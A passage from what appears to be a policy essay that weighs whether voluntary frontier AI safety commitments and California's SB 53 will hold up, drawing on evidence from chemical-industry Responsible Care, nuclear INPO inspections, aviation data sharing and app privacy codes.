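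Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the concern that enforcement makes promises vaguer, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and there is no public evidence that the law influenced it. Companies had also been loosening their frameworks before the law took effect. Researchers could test the concern by comparing framework revisions by developers above SB 53's revenue threshold with those by smaller developers that don't have the same duty, though the two groups also differ in money, products and public attention.

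SB 53 limits the retreat somewhat because a framework must cover a list of subjects and the company must publicly explain each revision. The law doesn't say how dangerous a model may be before stronger safeguards apply, or how long tests must last. A legislature could set minimum requirements for both and let companies promise more. The Illinois law avoids the problem because companies must get consent whatever they have promised, so they gain nothing from vaguer promises. Legislators could impose such a duty fairly easily for face scans because the forbidden conduct is simple to describe. For frontier models, they would first have to choose tests that remain meaningful as the technology changes, and companies that write their own tests have already had to replace several.

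## Evidence from other industries and differences between privacy and AI

So few companies adopted the NTIA's app code that it can't show what happens after many companies join a voluntary program. The chemical and nuclear industries offer better evidence, since their programs included most of the large producers. An accident at a chemical plant or a reactor can also kill people and discredit a whole industry, so in that respect these industries are closer to frontier AI than weather apps are.

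### Chemical companies that checked themselves

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, created a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. Earlier that decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

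Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which programs companies had to run, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

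King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 1987 to 1996. Their method had three steps:

1. Weight each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
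2. Predict each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and record how far above or below the prediction it was.
3. Compare how members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, and they then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox ran a stricter test that removed fixed differences between companies, they found no significant effect in either direction. That test relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160. They were therefore cautious about saying that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

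The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the program turned outside pressure toward companies that had not joined. But under the codes, members were also supposed to help their suppliers and customers improve. If they did, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved.

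The Seoul commitments have much the same design as Responsible Care, since each AI company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them. The 2026 accord adds an external auditor. Responsible Care now requires third-party audits too, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before this requirement, so their result doesn't show whether a program with audits works.

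### Which companies followed through

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied an EPA self-policing program in which companies also had to obey pollution laws. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they found that plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear at plants with clean records, but they found no evidence of improvement at plants with a history of violations.

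Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when plants keep such commitments. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's own wish to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

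The finding about threats complicates the bargaining theory behind penalty defaults. A threat may persuade a reluctant company to sign, but that company may then do little unless someone keeps checking. The privacy codes had neither a serious threat nor inspections behind them.

These results suggest that the most careful AI companies are a poor guide to how the whole group will behave. If Anthropic keeps a promise about testing, we can infer little about whether xAI will keep the same one.

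### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the nuclear industry set up a body to raise safety standards, and plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

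INPO has no legal power over its members, but it can put a lot of pressure on them. A presentation by Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists many of the tools it uses, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes what backs them.

1. Experienced evaluators, some of them on loan from other operators, inspect a plant against standards that the industry helped to write.
2. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade and follows up on the problems it found. It keeps the grade confidential, but briefs the operator's chief executive.
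3. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, uses the inspections when it sets premiums. It insures only INPO members.
4. If an operator still won't improve, INPO can take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can revoke the operator's license.

INPO has rarely used the last step. King and Lenox counted two cases in which it revealed an assessment to the NRC, one of which ended with the NRC ordering a shutdown. Trout describes INPO forcing out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

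The operators also had a financial reason to worry about each other. Since 1975, federal law has required all of them to contribute if a major accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. This shared liability led them to create INPO only after an accident showed them what it could mean. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, says the operators realized only "belatedly" that they were insuring one another.

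The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, treats it as a surprising success, but the evidence is a detailed case history with no comparison group like King and Lenox's non-members. The accident also brought a regulatory backlash, so nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement was due to INPO.

Shared interests can also lead companies to hide problems. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to come out. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. INPO's confidential grades carry a similar risk, but the NRC inspects the same plants and can punish violations. Under the 2026 accord, audit reports can be just as confidential, and no regulator has a role in checking them.

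### Aviation and the Oxford study

Airlines share safety data and don't compete on safety, according to The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025). Labor and government also take part. But much of the information is reported because the law requires it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) identifies mandatory incident reporting as one of the foundations of aviation safety.

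*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It uses regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, and concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important role in governing frontier AI. Its recommendations are mostly for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

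They chose two industries in which industry groups had been key to improving safety. That is a sensible way to learn how a good program works, but not how often industry programs succeed. Someone who studied only Responsible Care would be much more pessimistic about them.

### What separates the stronger programs from the weaker ones

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
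| Members | 130 to 160 companies | 27, by one NRC count | 6 |
| What one member's accident costs the others | Public trust, perhaps stricter laws | Public trust, stricter regulation and a share of the damages | Public trust, perhaps stricter laws |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants | The company, and an auditor it chooses |
| Who can act on a bad result | The association, which had expelled nobody | The insurer and the NRC | The company's board |

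The count of INPO members comes from the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which also says that operators supported INPO because each operator's actions affect all the others.

Scholars usually credit INPO's success to four conditions: few members, damage to all of them when one fails, inspection by peers, and backing from an insurer and a regulator. Responsible Care had only the second. The two cases differ in too many ways for us to tell which condition mattered most. King and Lenox thought sanctions did, and suggested that "informed outsiders" may need to administer them. An industry association is badly placed to do so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

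The accord has few members, and a failure by one would do some damage to the others. Its auditors could provide the inspection if the signers gave them enough access and independence, but the accord doesn't provide a regulator or an insurer. When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

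### Differences that favor the AI commitments

The privacy codes were meant for a great many app developers and drone operators, most of them obscure, while only a few companies build frontier models. In a small group, members can notice when someone breaks a promise, and one large company may care enough about the industry's reputation to do more than its share. This difference clearly favors voluntary commitments in AI, although Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the accord without any obvious penalty.

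AI companies also have more to lose from their own failures. When Drizzle, the weather app company, sold its users' locations, the harm fell on the users, and other app makers had no reason to care. A serious AI accident would hurt the developer and probably its rivals. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, noted that failed self-regulation often harms a whole industry. That gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it also tempts each of them to save money on safety and rely on the others' reputation.

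A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion is considering a release with a 1 percent chance of causing $3 trillion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $30 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $3 billion, so a profit of $5 billion would make the release look worthwhile to the developer. Fear of an accident therefore protects the public best against medium-sized accidents and worst against the largest ones.

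The public is also more concerned about AI than it was about app privacy. Trout describes general public pessimism about AI, whereas few people had strong views on how an app should list its data recipients. Nash studied environmental codes written by US trade associations and found that they arose only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought unsafe. Public concern therefore makes commitments more likely, but it does much less to ensure that companies keep them. Distrust of chemical companies led to Responsible Care, yet its members improved no faster than non-members.

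Many people who work at frontier AI companies care about safety, and some joined for that reason. The small firms for which the NTIA wrote its app code rarely had anyone whose main job was privacy. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company's own wish to behave well affects whether it follows through on its commitments. Employees who care about safety should therefore help most at companies where they can delay a launch, and should make very little difference if all they can do is write a memo.

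Even well-intentioned companies can make mistakes. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when several well-meaning groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group decides for everyone. If each of six developers had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 26 percent (1 − 0.95⁶). With 20 developers, it would be 64 percent. Sharing test results before a release would reduce this risk, and companies have little reason to refuse if they all want to avoid the same accident.

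### Differences that count against them

Competition is the most important difference that could make self-regulation harder for AI companies. When a nuclear operator shut down a reactor for repairs, it lost money, but most of its customers couldn't switch to another supplier. King and Lenox listed this weaker competition among the reasons for INPO's success. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. RAND, a research organization that studied seven US security compliance programs, questioned whether self-regulation would be adequate for frontier AI given competitive pressure.

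App makers competed too, but the privacy codes never asked them to delay a product. AI companies also compete across borders. INPO's members all have the same regulator, while an American AI company that pauses has no assurance that a Chinese one will do the same, and the US government may prefer that it not pause.

Compliance is harder to measure for AI than for apps or chemicals. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required plants to report their emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also identifies two problems specific to AI: models change quickly, and experts disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about the standards for a safe aircraft or an effective drug. An AI auditor may have to assess abilities that nobody has tested before, whereas an INPO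 inspector can compare a plant with others that have run for decades.

Finally, some developers have made no promises. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes voluntary AI governance as a minimum standard that binds only those who sign. This was less of a problem for privacy, because a kept promise was useful whatever other companies did. If Drizzle stopped selling locations, its users were better off even if every other weather app kept selling them. Holding back a dangerous AI model achieves much less if a foreign developer releases a similar one.

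Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this worse. A developer can't recall one after release, and users can remove its safeguards. The size of the problem depends on how far these models are behind the best closed ones. If they are a year behind, restraint by the leading companies gives others a year to prepare defenses, but a gap of a few weeks leaves almost no time. The problem is smaller for promises to prevent accidents inside a company, since better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face whatever other developers did.

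### The case that AI commitments will do better

An optimist could argue that frontier AI in 2026 looks more like nuclear power in 1979 than like the app industry in 2012. The industry consists of a handful of famous companies, and an accident at one of them has just led to subpoenas and lawsuits, some of which name several developers. The July break-in gave the industry a warning and did far less harm than it might have. The signers of the accord could use their regular meetings to set up a joint inspectorate.

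They would also have more legal support than the NTIA's codes did. California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the European code is tied to a law. Sridhar and McComiskey argued in *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability* that the FTC could enforce the 2023 White House commitments too. Both work for BBB National Programs, the self-regulation body, and the FTC has not yet tested their argument on those commitments.

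To supply the missing insurer, Trout proposes that Congress require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a company they owned together. Each developer would then pay for the others' carelessness and have a reason to inspect them. Trout has an interest in the idea as an employee of a firm that insures AI, but the nuclear industry's insurer shows that the arrangement can work. It would need a law, however, and Trout doesn't expect it to happen by default. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of an AI version of INPO, but one with "a very long way to go."

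### The case that they will do worse

A pessimist could reply that AI companies have copied the design of Responsible Care under worse conditions than the chemical industry's, because they are in a faster race and outsiders have less data about them. In the privacy talks, companies refused even a narrow rule that would have cost most of them very little, whereas the most important AI promises, such as delaying a dangerous model, could cost billions of dollars. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) concluded that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, but that voluntary programs would help build what formal regulation would need.

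The timing of INPO's creation also supports the pessimistic view. Operators created it after a reactor meltdown, which they could do because the damage was limited and the industry survived. If the first very serious AI accident is much larger, its lessons may come too late. When a privacy code failed, people were about as exposed as they had been before, and legislators could still act, as Illinois had already done.

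The pessimist's argument is strongest for promises to delay or stop, because a company that keeps them gives up revenue that a rival can take. It is weaker for promises to contain models during tests, tell other developers about break-ins or let outsiders inspect safeguards. These promises cost far less to keep, and a company that keeps them gains some protection even if its rivals break theirs. They are also the closest to what INPO's members agreed to do, though a nuclear operator that ignored its inspectors could lose its insurance and license.
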